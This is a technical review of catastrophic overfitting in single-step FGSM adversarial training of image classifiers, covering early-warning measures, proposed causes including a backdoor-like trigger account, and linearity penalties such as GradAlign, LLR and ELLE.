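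In *Time-Efficient Evaluation and Enhancement of Adversarial Robustness in Deep Neural Networks*, Lin (2025) studied abnormal examples in a CIFAR-style training run that used random-start FGSM at ε = 16/255 and collapsed in epoch 9. Abnormal examples were already present in epoch 8. Lin proposes a feedback loop in which the decision boundary is only slightly distorted at first, and training on the abnormal examples distorts it further, which produces more of them. In Teymourian and colleagues' FGSM run at ε = 8/255, the number of abnormal examples rose during the collapse, but only after the FGSM and PGD accuracies had diverged.

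Both observations can be right. Unusual images may produce a few abnormal examples early, while the large increase comes late. The runs also differed in ε and in the attack's starting point, so the order of events could differ between them.

The increase can come late because a weak attack can still raise the loss. Suppose the loss on the overshoot curve is 3 + t − kt², and k grows during training, so the curve gradually bends. The next table shows the effect of a full FGSM step to t = 8. PertAlign is computed without a random start and can only be 1 or −1 because there is only one direction.

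| k | PertAlign | Linearization error | FGSM gain | Best gain | Shortfall | Abnormal? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/24 | 1 | −2.67 | 5.33 | 5.33 | 0.00 | No |
| 1/12 | −1 | −5.33 | 2.67 | 3.00 | 0.33 | No |
| 1/9 | −1 | −7.11 | 0.89 | 2.25 | 1.36 | No |
| 1/6 | −1 | −10.67 | −2.67 | 1.50 | 4.17 | Yes |

The gradient at the end of the step reverses once k exceeds 1/16, which is also where the shortfall begins. The example becomes abnormal only when k exceeds 1/8, twice that curvature. The linearization error grows from the start, even while FGSM is still optimal, so it changes first on this curve, but it has no natural threshold for a warning.

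### Which measure gives the earliest warning

In Teymourian and colleagues' FGSM run on CIFAR-10, PertAlign and gradient alignment both began to fall about 50 batches before the FGSM and PGD accuracies visibly separated. The share of abnormal examples changed only after the separation, as did the KL divergence between the predictions for clean and attacked images, which measures how much the two sets of class probabilities differ.

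Teymourian and colleagues describe the ELLE error inconsistently. In a figure caption, they list it among the measures that react later, but in the appendix they say it starts rising at about the same batch as PertAlign and peaks much later. The appendix is more specific, and a small early rise followed by a late peak would fit both descriptions. They also had to take the logarithm of the error and then shift and scale it by hand to make the change visible, so an automatic alarm might well have missed the early rise.

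They claim that PertAlign consistently signals a collapse earlier than other measures. This run supports a weaker claim, since gradient alignment fell at the same time and the ELLE error may have started to rise then too. PertAlign's clear advantage is that it takes less computation. It also stays between −1 and 1, which makes a threshold easier to choose.

A lead of 50 batches is short, about an eighth of an epoch with 128 images per batch. It is still useful if the measure is available at every batch, because a trainer could stop or change the attack before accuracy falls. A drop in PertAlign can also be temporary. In another of Teymourian and colleagues' runs, it fell as the network collapsed, recovered as the network regained some robustness, and fell again as the network collapsed a second time.

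Pan's warning, a decline in the cosine between the FGSM and PGD directions, lasted 200 to 300 batches. The difference may be partly due to how the two studies set the start and end points. Pan's smoothing can make a decline seem to begin earlier. Teymourian and colleagues read the start of the drop from a plot of individual batches, and they set the end point where two accuracies visibly separated rather than where one fell.

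Another difference is that large gradient entries dominate PertAlign and gradient alignment, while Pan's cosine compares perturbations in which nearly every pixel value has moved by a similar amount. In Pan's cosine, a small gradient entry that changes sign therefore counts about as much as a large one. If the small entries become unreliable first, the attack directions will diverge while the gradients still look similar. PGD also recomputes its direction ten times, and small differences can accumulate over those steps.

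This would explain a long decline in Pan's cosine followed by a sudden drop in PertAlign, but nobody seems to have recorded both on the same run at this resolution, and some of Pan's runs showed no long decline. For now, the two lead times measure different things, so 250 batches against 50 does not show that Pan's cosine is the better warning sign.

For monitoring, the computation a measure needs matters as much as its lead time. The table gives the extra computation per image during plain FGSM training, which already computes the clean loss, its gradient and the loss at the attacked image.

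| Quantity | Extra cost | What it detects | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient alignment | One forward and one backward pass | Gradients that change across most of the box | Bends that lie only along the attack direction |
| PertAlign | Almost none | A gradient that turns during the attack's step | Distortion near the clean image, if the attack has a random start |
| Cosine between FGSM and PGD perturbations | Ten forward and backward passes with PGD-10 | Steps in the wrong direction | Overshoots, and failures that PGD shares |
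| FGSM–PGD loss gap | Ten forward and backward passes with PGD-10 | Higher losses that PGD reaches and FGSM does not | Failures that PGD shares |
| Linearization error at the FGSM point | Almost none | A gain that differs from the predicted one | Higher losses elsewhere in the box |
| Worst-case linearization error | About 50 forward and backward passes | Strong non-linearity almost anywhere in the box | Whether the non-linearity harms the attack |
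| ELLE error | Three forward passes | Curvature along typical random lines | Bends in a few directions, and curvatures that cancel |
| Share of abnormal adversarial examples | Almost none | Attacks that lower the loss | Weak attacks that still raise it a little |

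## What makes the loss surface bend

A collapsed network rarely recovers because, once the loss surface has bent, FGSM stops producing the examples that would straighten it. A separate question is what first bends the surface, and why this happens after a dozen epochs of normal training. Researchers have looked for the cause in the network's filters, the length of the training step, the training images, the perturbations and the noise in the weight updates.

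### One noise-sensitive filter

Andriushchenko and Flammarion found that after the small four-filter network collapsed at ε = 10/255, one of its filters had become a variant of the Laplace filter, a standard tool for finding edges in images. A simple Laplace filter adds up the brightness of a pixel's four neighbours and subtracts four times the brightness of the pixel itself. The result is zero in an evenly lit area and large at an edge.

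Such a filter is very sensitive to noise. On an evenly lit patch with a brightness of 0.5, the Laplace filter outputs zero, and adding random noise of up to 10/255 to each pixel value typically changes that output by 0.10. A filter that averages the five pixels outputs 0.5 on the same patch, and the noise typically changes that by only 0.01. If the Laplace filter also has a bias of −0.02, its ReLU is off on every evenly lit patch, and the noise switches it on in about 44% of them. Each switch changes the input gradient at that patch.

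In the four-filter network, the Laplace-like filter was off in most patches of a clean image, and a little noise switched it on in nearly half of them. As in the one-filter example, switching the filter on in so many extra patches lowers the gradient alignment.

The filter kept its direction until the end of training, but its weights and the output weights attached to it grew far larger than those of the other three filters. When Andriushchenko and Flammarion set the filter to zero, gradient alignment rose from 0.08 to 0.71, roughly its value before the collapse. This is strong evidence that one filter caused most of the non-linearity in this network, though it doesn't explain why training made the filter grow. They could not find a comparable filter in deep networks.

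When a deep network collapses, the damage seems to be spread over many layers that work together. Pan compared a healthy copy of an 18-layer network with a collapsed copy from shortly afterwards. Eight of the network's weight tensors (the blocks of weights that make up its layers) accounted for 58% of the squared change. But restoring the most-changed tensors to their healthy values raised PGD-10 accuracy only from 4.3% to 13.3%, while the healthy copy scored 40.9%. Restoring a random selection of the same size lowered it to 1.0%.

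Sensitivity to fine detail may still contribute there. In *Catastrophic overfitting can be induced with discriminative non-robust features*, Ortiz-Jimenez, de Jorge and colleagues (2022) blurred the CIFAR-10 images by removing their high-frequency components. FGSM training at ε = 8/255 then reached 47.0% accuracy under PGD instead of collapsing to 0.0%. At 16/255 it still collapsed on the blurred images, although PGD training on them reached 28.4%. Fine detail therefore contributes to the collapse at 8/255, but a network can collapse without it at 16/255.

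### Training only at the edge of the box

Kim and colleagues proposed that FGSM training distorts the decision boundary because every perturbation has the same size. In Huang and colleagues' summary of the idea, training may lower the loss only near the edge of the perturbation box, while the loss inside it rises. This explains well why a collapsed network classifies images correctly after a full FGSM step but not after a short one.

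Leaving out the interior of the box is evidently not enough to make training collapse. Andriushchenko and Flammarion tested this by changing PGD-10 training so that each finished perturbation was moved to a corner of the box, with every pixel value changed by exactly ε. The network then trained only at the corners, as it would with FGSM. Over five runs at ε = 8/255, it reached 50.64% accuracy under PGD, compared with 50.48% for ordinary PGD training and 0.00% for FGSM. The important difference seems to be how each attack arrives at its corner. PGD recomputes its gradient inside the box, so a distortion there can change which corner it reaches.

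A second difficulty is that the network in Kang and Moosavi-Dezfooli's one-step DeepFool runs collapsed without fixed-length steps and without a band of wrong answers near the clean image. In their FGSM run, the band appeared only after the whole attack direction had stopped working. The distorted boundary therefore looks more like a result of the collapse than its cause.

Andriushchenko and Flammarion put more weight on the Euclidean length of the perturbation, because a longer step makes the linear approximation worse. This also gave them a new explanation for why a random start helps. If FGSM starts at a random point in the box, takes a step of size α and is projected back, the typical length of the perturbation is

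√n · √( −α³/(6ε) + α²/2 + ε²/3 ),

where n is the number of pixel values. Plain FGSM has a length of ε√n. With ε = 8/255 and the recommended step of 1.25ε, the formula gives about 7/255 times √n, which is the length of a plain FGSM step of 7/255.

They therefore trained with that shorter step and no randomness. Using the best version from each run, they measured 45.35% accuracy under PGD, compared with 45.60% for random-start FGSM and 36.35% for plain FGSM with the full step. At this ε, shorter perturbations could account for the entire benefit that Wong and colleagues had attributed to more varied ones.

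But length alone can't explain the collapse. Kang and Moosavi-Dezfooli left out the projection after a random start, which makes the perturbations longer, and the largest ε without a collapse rose from 8/255 to 11/255. A long step is risky when it relies on a gradient from the clean image, but apparently less so when much of the length comes from random noise that the attack adds before computing the gradient.

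### Images with large gradients

Huang and colleagues asked whether some training images are more likely to cause a collapse than others. They first trained an 18-layer network on CIFAR-10 using random-start FGSM with ε = 8/255 and a step size of 10/255, and this run did not collapse. They then ranked the images by the length of their input gradients, averaged over all 30 epochs.

They then trained a new network with a longer step of 14/255 to make it collapse. The loss surface became distorted first for the 10% of images with the largest gradients and stayed much smoother for the 10% with the smallest.

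This could just mean that the first group is affected most by a collapse that every image helps to cause. To test this, they also trained networks on only the 20%, 30% or 40% of images with the largest or smallest gradients, using the same number of weight updates each time. None of these networks collapsed with a step of 10/255, but as the step got longer, the networks trained on large-gradient images collapsed first. The classes were almost equally common in every group, with shares between 8.98% and 10.86%, so the difference does not come from a few difficult classes.

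This is good evidence that the choice of images shifts the step length at which training fails. It's less clear that gradient size itself is responsible, because images with large gradients are often harder to classify. In Pan's experiment, the images that lost their robustness first had small margins. In logistic regression, margins that small would make the gradients about 60% larger than those of the other images. Huang's large gradients and Pan's small margins may therefore both reflect how hard the images are to classify.

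The result also does not explain why hard images would bend the surface. Huang and colleagues suggest that the loss on these images is so sensitive to perturbations that the network lowers it only at the attacked points instead of throughout the box. This is the edge-only account applied to a subset of the images, and PGD training restricted to corners is a problem for it here too.

### Features in the data

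If the difficulty of the images matters, then changing the images should be able to start a collapse. Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues did this by adding an easy clue to each one. Their new image is

x̃ = x + β · v(y),

where v(y) is a pattern of pluses and minuses that is the same for every image of class y, and β is the pattern's strength. They built the patterns from broad, smooth waves, which overlap strongly with the content of natural images. With β = 8/255, the pattern changes every pixel value by 8 brightness steps, and a network could in principle read the class from the pattern alone.

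Whether it could do so under attack depends on β and ε. If β is less than ε, the attacker can cancel the pattern completely. If β is 8/255 and ε is 6/255, the attacker can weaken the pattern from 8 brightness steps to 2 but can't reverse it. The weakened pattern would be enough on a blank image, but it is easily lost in a photograph because the scene also has light and dark areas along the same waves. The pattern is then unreliable on attacked images, even though it is a perfect clue on clean ones.

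Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues trained an 18-layer network on these images with FGSM and tested it with 50-step PGD. They chose ε = 4/255 and 6/255 because FGSM training on the original CIFAR-10 images does not collapse at those values. With a weak pattern, the results were about the same as on the original images. With a strong one, the network was very robust because the attack could not erase the pattern. When the pattern's strength, β, was close to ε, training collapsed and accuracy under PGD fell to zero. At ε = 2/255, training did not collapse for any β. At ε = 8/255, where training collapses even on the original images, it collapsed for most values of β.

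All of these runs used the same network and attack, so the change in the images must have caused the collapse. Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues also produced the collapse on four other image datasets, with a larger network, with perturbations limited by Euclidean length, and with random patterns instead of smooth waves.

To find out what the networks had learned, the researchers tested them on three sets of images: one with the right patterns, one without patterns, and one in which each class carried another class's pattern. In these runs, β was 8/255 and ε was 6/255.

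- An ordinarily trained network was nearly perfect with the right patterns, no better than guessing without them and almost always wrong with mismatched ones. It had learned only the patterns.
- A PGD-trained network did best with the right patterns but still classified many images correctly in the other two sets, so it combined the patterns with the photographs' own content.
- The FGSM-trained network behaved like the PGD-trained one until about epoch 8. Then it collapsed and became like the ordinary network, having largely forgotten how to use the photographs.

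Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues conclude that the collapse is a shortcut. A network tends to rely on an easily learned feature, but while the attack works, it has to combine that feature with others that are harder to learn. The researchers conjecture that this requires a more non-linear network. The added curvature eventually breaks FGSM, and without an effective attack, the network goes back to relying on the easy feature.

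Their curvature measurements fit this order of events. The largest eigenvalue of the input Hessian, averaged over 100 training images, rose steeply before epoch 8 under both FGSM and PGD training. It then levelled off with PGD but shot up with FGSM, ending about 100 times higher. PGD training gains little from misleading FGSM, so the first rise in curvature must have some other cause. A weak attack matters only later, when it fails to stop the rise.

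The largest eigenvalue measures upward curvature, which alone doesn't make FGSM fail. The perturbations are more direct evidence that FGSM did fail. Before the collapse, they were partly aligned with the injected patterns, as expected from an attack on a network that uses those patterns. Afterwards they looked like noise, even though the network now relied on the patterns almost completely.

A control experiment tested whether the patterns have to interact with the photographs. Before adding the patterns, the researchers removed from each photograph everything that lay along the same waves, so that a linear classifier could use the patterns robustly whenever β was larger than ε. Training did not collapse at any combination of β and ε they tried, and curvature stayed low under both FGSM and PGD in the runs where they measured it. The networks also learned little about the photographs, judging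 by how poorly simple classifiers could recognize the original images from the networks' internal features. Adding an easy clue is therefore not enough to cause collapse, because the network must also need to combine that clue with something else.

This evidence establishes a cause of collapse on altered images, but the case for natural images is weaker. The original CIFAR-10 images contain no added patterns, and no one has identified the easy and hard features that would play the same roles in them. Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues report that curvature on the original images at ε = 8/255 follows the same two stages: it is similar under FGSM and PGD training at first, then rises sharply under FGSM. Their account predicts this, but other causes could produce similar curves.

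The induced collapse can also differ from the natural one. When ordinary FGSM training collapses, a ten-step PGD attack is usually enough to find adversarial examples. On ImageNet-100 with injected patterns, even PGD failed to find any after the collapse, and only AutoAttack showed that the network was not robust.

### A learned trigger

Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) look for the easy clue in the perturbation instead of the photograph in *Unveiling the Backdoor Mechanism Hidden Behind Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training*. In a backdoor attack, someone adds a trigger, such as a small pattern, to some training images so that the network later gives a chosen answer whenever the trigger appears. Similarly, in "unlearnable" data, every training image carries a small perturbation that indicates its correct label, so the network learns the perturbations and does badly on clean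 images.

An FGSM perturbation could also give away the correct label, as in label leaking. Zhao and colleagues argue that a collapsed network has learned to read the label from the perturbation through a separate pathway. They describe the collapse as a weak form of unlearnable data, in which the network still learns something from the photographs and so keeps fair accuracy on clean images. They offer several experiments in support, most on CIFAR-10 at ε = 16/255.

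In the main experiment, they kept a running average of the signed perturbations for each class and penalized perturbations that were close to their class average. If the network depends on a pattern shared within each class, the penalty should remove it. Without the penalty, random-start FGSM training ended with 0.00% accuracy under both 50-step PGD and AutoAttack. With it, accuracy was 21.00% under PGD and 14.76% under AutoAttack. The penalty also prevented the collapse in a second network, on CIFAR-100 and with a different one-step method.

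The result is hard to interpret, though, because the penalty, as Zhao and colleagues write it, depends on the weights only through the signs of the gradient. The derivative of a sign is zero almost everywhere, so standard software would get no weight update from the penalty. If their code uses the unsigned gradient or some smooth substitute, the penalty also changes the input gradients in other ways, which might prevent a collapse whether or not there is a trigger.

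They also tried treatments that work on backdoored networks. One epoch of ordinary training on clean images could make FGSM training work again on a collapsed network, although the collapse tended to return. Collapsed networks had a few convolutional weights far from their layer's average. Penalizing these outliers prevented the collapse in all three runs, while an ordinary penalty on large weights did not.

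The same outlier penalty worked on unlearnable data in which every image of a class had the same perturbation. At a perturbation size of 6/255, the penalty raised clean accuracy from 10.05% to 86.48%, but at 8/255 accuracy reached only 46.57%. This is the best evidence that the two problems have something in common, though they could still share an unusual set of weights rather than a trigger.

Some of the measurements conflict with the idea that the perturbations contain triggers that give away the class. Such triggers should make the perturbations of different classes easier to separate. Zhao and colleagues could tell them apart in a healthy network, but after the collapse they overlapped almost completely. They take the overlap as a sign that a separate pathway now dominates the gradient, and they accept that class-specific triggers make up only a small part of the perturbations. They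 also found that perturbations within a class were less alike under FGSM training than under PGD training, which does not collapse.

A small shared pattern could still have a large effect on the network, so these measurements don't rule out the account. A more direct test would be to add the FGSM perturbation of one image to an image of another class. If the perturbation is a trigger, the network's prediction should tend to move toward the first image's class.

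### Drift in the weights

Pan tested whether training bends the loss surface because this lowers the training loss. If so, the collapsed weights should have a clearly lower loss than healthy ones nearby, but Pan didn't find such a difference.

The comparison uses an exponential moving average of the weights. After every batch, the average w̄ is updated to 0.9995w̄ + 0.0005w, where w is the current weights, so it mostly reflects the last 2,000 batches or so. When the current weights lost their robustness, the averaged network stayed at 44–46% accuracy under PGD-10. Pan then moved from the averaged weights to the current ones in a straight line:

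w(α) = w̄ + α(w − w̄), with α from 0 to 1.

At each point on the line, Pan computed new FGSM examples and measured the training loss on them, as well as the model's accuracy under PGD-10. Pan repeated this for 12 pairs of averaged and current weights, saved 100 batches apart, six from before the collapse and six from after.

Along every line, the training loss varied by no more than 7.5% in either direction. In the six pairs from after the collapse, PGD-10 accuracy fell by between 69% and 77% of its initial level, mostly after α passed 0.6 to 0.8. The collapsed end did not have a lower training loss than the averaged end. No barrier of high loss separated the two, so training could move freely from one to the other.

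Pan concludes that the weights drift in directions that barely affect the training loss. The loss gradient along such a direction is close to zero, so weight updates neither push the network that way nor pull it back. Random differences between batches can then carry the weights along it until robustness is gone. On this view, training neither rewards nor penalizes masking.

The existence of a degenerate minimum is consistent with this, because a robust network can reach an equally low training loss. The stronger claim that a lower loss draws training toward the misleading solution does conflict with it. If that claim were true, the loss should fall toward the collapsed weights, but Pan found it nearly flat.

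I would be cautious about how level Pan's loss is, partly because Pan trained with label smoothing of 0.4, which spreads part of the target over the wrong classes and keeps the loss well above zero. On the usual definition with ten classes, the lowest possible loss is about 1.44, while guessing gives 2.30. If Pan's loss includes the smoothing, a band of ±7.5% around 1.9 is about 0.29 wide, a third of the range between guessing and the best possible result, so the loss could improve substantially without leaving the band.

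The second reason is that the line starts at averaged weights. Averaging removes some of the noise from individual updates and usually lowers the loss. The collapsed weights could therefore have a lower loss than the unaveraged weights from just before the collapse, but no lower than the averaged weights. Comparing the unaveraged weights before and after the collapse would test directly whether training lowered the loss. Accuracy under FGSM doubled in Andriushchenko and Flammarion's run, which suggests that it did, since higher accuracy normally goes with a lower loss on FGSM examples.

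The argument for random drift also has a problem. Pan states that the squared displacement of the weights grows in proportion to the number of updates T, while that of their running average shrinks as 1/T. But the running average of a random walk also drifts, with a mean squared displacement about a third of the walk's own. A simpler explanation is that the average stayed robust because it lags behind the current weights. After 100 batches at new weights, it has moved only about 5% of the way toward them. In published CIFAR-10 training records, the average also collapsed in 4 of 11 cases, between 6 and 24 epochs after the current weights did.

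Pan also concedes that the assumption of drift without a preferred direction fails for plain FGSM training, where a persistent bias shifts the average. The interpolation experiment measured plain FGSM training, so something must have been pushing those weights in a consistent direction, perhaps a small reward for misleading FGSM or a preference for easier features.

The preprint *ZeroGrad* reports that the weights of three convolutional kernels changed by an unusually large amount in the same epoch as the collapse. This is compatible with Pan's level path, because a large change can leave the training loss nearly the same, but it doesn't look much like slow, random drift. The change might also be a consequence of the collapse, since a network that suddenly trains on easy examples has much to relearn.

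### Which explanations fit together

Several of these accounts describe different parts of one process. Curvature could first rise because the network needs to combine easy and hard features. The FGSM step would then fail first on images with large gradients, and long steps would make failure more likely. The non-linearity might end up in one filter in a very small network, and it would be spread over many layers in a deep one. The band of wrong answers inside the box would form last. Pan's nearly level path could also fit, if the pull toward easy features is too weak to show clearly in the training loss.

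The accounts still make different predictions:

| Proposed cause | What it predicts | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|
| One noise-sensitive filter | Removing a few filters restores linearity | True in a four-filter network, but no such filter found in deep ones |
| Training only at the edge of the box | Any attack that trains only at the corners leads to a collapse | False for PGD moved to the corners |
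| Images with large gradients | Training on these images alone leads to a collapse at shorter steps | Supported on CIFAR-10 |
| Interacting features | Changing only the images can start or prevent a collapse | Supported by injected patterns, and by blurring at 8/255 but not at 16/255 |
| A learned trigger | A perturbation carries its class with it to other images | Indirect and mixed |
| Random weight drift | Noisier weight updates bring the collapse sooner, with no gain in training loss | A nearly level path, but a biased drift |

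The trigger and feature accounts differ on what a collapsed network uses to classify an FGSM image. In the trigger account, the perturbation helps the network find the right class. In the feature account, the network has gone back to easy features in the image, and the perturbation hardly matters. The feature account fits the injected data better, because the network depended on the added patterns and the perturbations had become noise. A natural collapse could involve both, especially where accuracy is higher on FGSM images than on clean ones.

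The random drift and feature accounts differ on whether anything pushes the network toward a collapse. Drift alone does not explain why a pattern of strength β ≈ ε should reliably cause a collapse while weaker and stronger patterns do not, or why removing the overlap with the photographs should prevent it. The feature account is therefore currently the best-supported explanation of how the bending starts, although its strongest evidence comes from altered images.

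## Whether keeping the loss linear prevents the collapse

Linearity and robustness disappear at nearly the same time, but the timing alone doesn't show that one disappearance causes the other. A better test is to keep the loss nearly linear in the input during training. If this prevents the collapse, linearity probably matters. If the loss is exactly linear throughout the perturbation box, PGD cannot do better than FGSM, so catastrophic overfitting cannot occur. It is less clear whether approximate linearity, enforced at a few sampled points, is enough in a deep network, or whether a network can stay robust without it.

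### Penalizing gradients that turn

Andriushchenko and Flammarion added a penalty called GradAlign to FGSM training. It acts directly on gradient alignment, so the trainer minimizes

L(x + δ_FGSM) + λ · [1 − cos(∇ₓL(x), ∇ₓL(x + η))].

Here η is a random perturbation from the box and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The part in brackets is zero when the two gradients are parallel. Training takes about three times as long as plain FGSM training because the penalty requires the gradient of a gradient.

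The next table gives results for an 18-layer network on CIFAR-10, averaged over five seeds. The attack is PGD with 50 steps and ten restarts. All figures are for the network at the end of training, so they would reflect a late collapse.

| Training method | Clean, ε = 8/255 | Under PGD, 8/255 | Clean, ε = 16/255 | Under PGD, 16/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 85.16% | 0.02% | 73.76% | 0.00% |
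| FGSM from a random start | 84.32% | 45.10% | 72.18% | 0.00% |
| FGSM with GradAlign | 81.00% | 47.58% | 58.46% | 28.88% |
| PGD-2 | 82.15% | 48.43% | 68.65% | 9.92% |
| PGD-2 with GradAlign | 81.16% | 47.76% | 61.38% | 29.80% |
| PGD-10 | 81.88% | 50.04% | 60.28% | 33.24% |

GradAlign prevented the collapse at every ε up to 16/255. It also helped two-step PGD at 16/255, where some runs had collapsed without it, but not at 8/255, where none had. A penalty that improved robustness in general should have helped in both cases.

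Varying the strength of the penalty had the effect one would expect if linearity prevents the collapse. At 16/255, some or all runs collapsed when λ was small. Accuracy under PGD was highest at λ = 2, stayed above about 26% for λ between 0.25 and 4, and fell slowly beyond that. The researchers chose λ using test images, which may inflate the accuracies slightly but can't explain why the collapses stopped.

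They also tried two much larger limits. At 24/255, the network had 41.80% clean accuracy and 17.07% under PGD. At 32/255, the figures were 23.07% and 12.93%, hardly better than the 10% a network would get by always giving the same answer. Neither run collapsed, but the second is weak evidence because a network that has learned so little has little robustness to lose.

AutoAttack, which is stronger than PGD, did not reveal failures that PGD had missed. At 8/255, it lowered the GradAlign network's accuracy to 44.54%, about three points below the PGD figure. The accuracy of the network trained with random-start FGSM dropped by a similar amount, to 42.80%. At 16/255, the GradAlign network still had 20.56% accuracy under AutoAttack.

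### Other penalties on the gradient

GradAlign could also work by restricting the network in some way that has little to do with linearity. Andriushchenko and Flammarion's experiments with two other penalties offer a partial check. They combined FGSM training with either the squared length of the input gradient or the CURE penalty, which is the squared difference between the gradients at the clean image and at the FGSM point.

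| Penalty added to FGSM training | Under PGD, ε = 8/255 | Under PGD, ε = 16/255 |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient length | 46.69% | 13.64% (± 11.2) |
| CURE | 47.25% | 25.38% (± 0.29) |
| GradAlign | 47.58% | 28.88% (± 0.70) |

All three penalties prevented the collapse at 8/255, although the first doesn't compare gradients at two points. GradAlign's success at 8/255 is therefore not specific to linearity. Short gradients may limit how much the surface bends, but they also make it flatter. At 16/255, only the two penalties that compare gradients gave stable results, which is better evidence that changes in the gradient are the problem.

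The researchers also computed GradAlign's second gradient at the FGSM point instead of a random point. This made no substantial difference, even though the two points lie in very different parts of the box.

Other teams found GradAlign harder to use. At 16/255, Abad Rocamora and colleagues measured an average clean accuracy of 44.35% with a standard deviation of 15.32 points, so some runs must have gone badly. De Jorge and colleagues could not find a competitive setting for a wide 28-layer network on SVHN at 6/255 or above. At each setting, some or all of their runs produced networks that gave nearly the same output for every image. This failure differs from catastrophic overfitting because such a network also does badly under FGSM. But a constant output makes the loss perfectly flat, so a strong penalty on non-linearity can push training toward it.

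### Penalizing the error of the linear prediction

Qin and colleagues removed adversarial examples from the main training loss altogether. Their local linearity regularizer, or LLR, minimizes

L(x) + λ · γ(ε, x) + μ · |δᵀ∇ₓL(x)|,

where γ is the worst linearization error in the box and δ is the perturbation that produces it. The three terms favour correct answers on clean images, a straight surface, and a shallow slope toward δ. Finding δ still takes an inner attack, but a few steps are usually enough.

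On ImageNet at ε = 4/255, a 152-layer network trained with LLR and two inner steps reached 47.0% accuracy under a strong attack, compared with 39.7% for adversarial training with 30 PGD steps. The 47.0% was the best published result for that setting in 2019. LLR also had higher clean accuracy, at 72.7% compared with 69.2%, and trained in 7 hours instead of 36 on the same 128 processor cores. The test used 1,000 images, which gives a standard error of about 1.6 points, so the 7.3-point gap under attack is unlikely to be chance. At ε = 16/255, LLR had no advantage. Its accuracy under attack was 6.1%, compared with 6.3% for adversarial training, and its clean accuracy was about 13 points lower.

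On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, a wide 40-layer network reached 52.81% accuracy with LLR and 49.79% with adversarial training under the attack that targets each wrong class separately. Switching to this attack from a weaker one lowered accuracy by 2.1 points for LLR and 5.5 points for adversarial training. One would expect the smaller drop if LLR had made the gradients more reliable.

The most direct test was to set μ to zero, so that training penalized the linearization error but not the slope. With two inner steps, the network reached 44.50% accuracy under the strongest attack, while adversarial training with two PGD steps gave 0%. Both methods computed the same number of gradients for the inner search, so the difference seems to come from what they searched for.

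Two-step adversarial training does not always fail at 8/255, which weakens the comparison. Andriushchenko and Flammarion reached 48.43% with it, using a smaller network. They attribute the difference partly to their learning-rate schedule, which can act like early stopping, and partly to the choice of attack steps. The comparison shows that a linearity penalty can produce a robust network, but not that two-step adversarial training needs one.

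### A straight surface can still be steep

A linear loss makes the worst perturbation easy to find, but it doesn't make that perturbation harmless. Qin and colleagues bound the change in the loss by two terms:

|L(x + δ) − L(x)| ≤ |δᵀ∇ₓL(x)| + γ(ε, x).

Linearity removes only the second term. An attacker can still raise the loss a lot if the slope is steep. The logistic regression model that Goodfellow and colleagues attacked in 2014 has a gradient alignment of exactly 1, yet FGSM raised its error rate to 99%.

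The penalties differ greatly on such a model. If a logistic regression model has a clean margin of 2 and the best attack in the box lowers the margin by 4, the probability of the correct class falls from 88% to 12%. The loss rises by 2.00, while the linear approximation from the gradient gives a rise of only 0.48. The GradAlign penalty is zero because the gradient never changes direction. The worst linearization error is 1.52, so LLR would penalize this model heavily.

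GradAlign therefore depends on the FGSM examples to make the network robust. Its penalty keeps those examples harmful, and training on them makes the loss less steep. LLR doesn't need them because a cross-entropy loss that barely curves is usually not steep either. Qin and colleagues still found that adding the slope term improved results on some datasets, especially ImageNet.

CURE shows a similar pattern. Its original form, which uses no adversarial examples in the main loss, reached 36.30% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under 20-step PGD. Combined with FGSM training, CURE reached 47.25% under a stronger attack. The training set-ups differed, but the gap is large enough to suggest that a curvature penalty works better with adversarial examples.

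### ELLE and the cost of linearity

ELLE, the penalty of Abad Rocamora and colleagues, avoids differentiating an input gradient. It adds the squared interpolation error between random points to the FGSM loss:

L(x + δ_FGSM) + λ · [L(x_c) − (1 − α)L(xₐ) − αL(x_b)]².

The points xₐ and x_b are random, and x_c lies between them. A variant called ELLE-A starts with λ = 0 and raises it to its maximum only when the error is unusually large compared with earlier batches. λ then shrinks until the next large error.

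The next table compares AutoAttack accuracy on CIFAR-10 after 30 epochs. The LLR row is for a faster version of the method, which measures the linearization error at a random point instead of searching for the worst one.

| Training method | AutoAttack, ε = 8/255 | AutoAttack, ε = 16/255 |
|---|---|---|
| LLR at random points | 42.18% | 16.92% |
| CURE | 43.60% | 18.25% |
| GradAlign | 44.66% | 17.46% |
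| ELLE | 42.78% | 18.28% |
| ELLE-A | 44.32% | 18.03% |
| PGD-10 | 46.95% | 24.77% |

Training took 5.06 minutes with plain FGSM, 6.29 with ELLE and 15.89 with GradAlign. ELLE's main drawback is memory use, because each image needs three extra points.

ELLE didn't collapse in any of the tests, which went up to ε = 26/255 on CIFAR-10 and 12/255 on SVHN and included a 200-epoch schedule. If the collapse requires the loss surface to bend in many directions at once, straightening it along random lines may be enough to prevent it. The penalty could also limit the network in some broader way, and these experiments don't separate the two explanations.

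None of the penalties made one-step training as good as training with PGD-10. The gap under AutoAttack was at least 2 points at 8/255 and more than 6 at 16/255. Preventing the collapse evidently doesn't give FGSM training all the benefits of a stronger attack.

### Shortening the step

Instead of making the loss more linear, a trainer can rely on the gradient over a shorter distance. Andriushchenko and Flammarion proved that random-start FGSM does this on average. Considering one pixel value is enough to show why. Suppose the loss gradient for that pixel is positive, its starting perturbation is uniform between −ε and ε, and the attack takes a step of size α before projecting the perturbation back into that range.

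1. The step carries the pixel value past ε with probability α/(2ε), and the projection then sets it to ε. These cases contribute αε/2 to the average squared change.
2. In the remaining cases, the final value is spread evenly between α − ε and ε. These contribute [ε³ − (α − ε)³]/(6ε).
3. The sum is −α³/(6ε) + α²/2 + ε²/3. A negative gradient gives the same result by symmetry.

Multiplying by the number of pixel values and taking the square root gives the length formula from the discussion of training at the edge of the box. The length rises from 58% of a plain FGSM step at α = 0 to 100% at α = 2ε, where every pixel value ends at an edge.

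The PGD runs that trained only at corners of the box are evidence against the idea that a random start helps by making the perturbations more varied. Two-step PGD also reached about the same accuracy with a random start (48.07%) as without one (48.43%), using the better step size for each.

Andriushchenko and Flammarion also matched the random start's robustness with a plain FGSM step of 7/255, but they used the best version of each run, so the test compares peak robustness, not stability. Apart from the limits on valid pixel values, training with that shorter step is the same as plain FGSM training at ε = 7/255, which is above the 6/255 limit the same study found. Some of those runs would probably have collapsed if training had continued.

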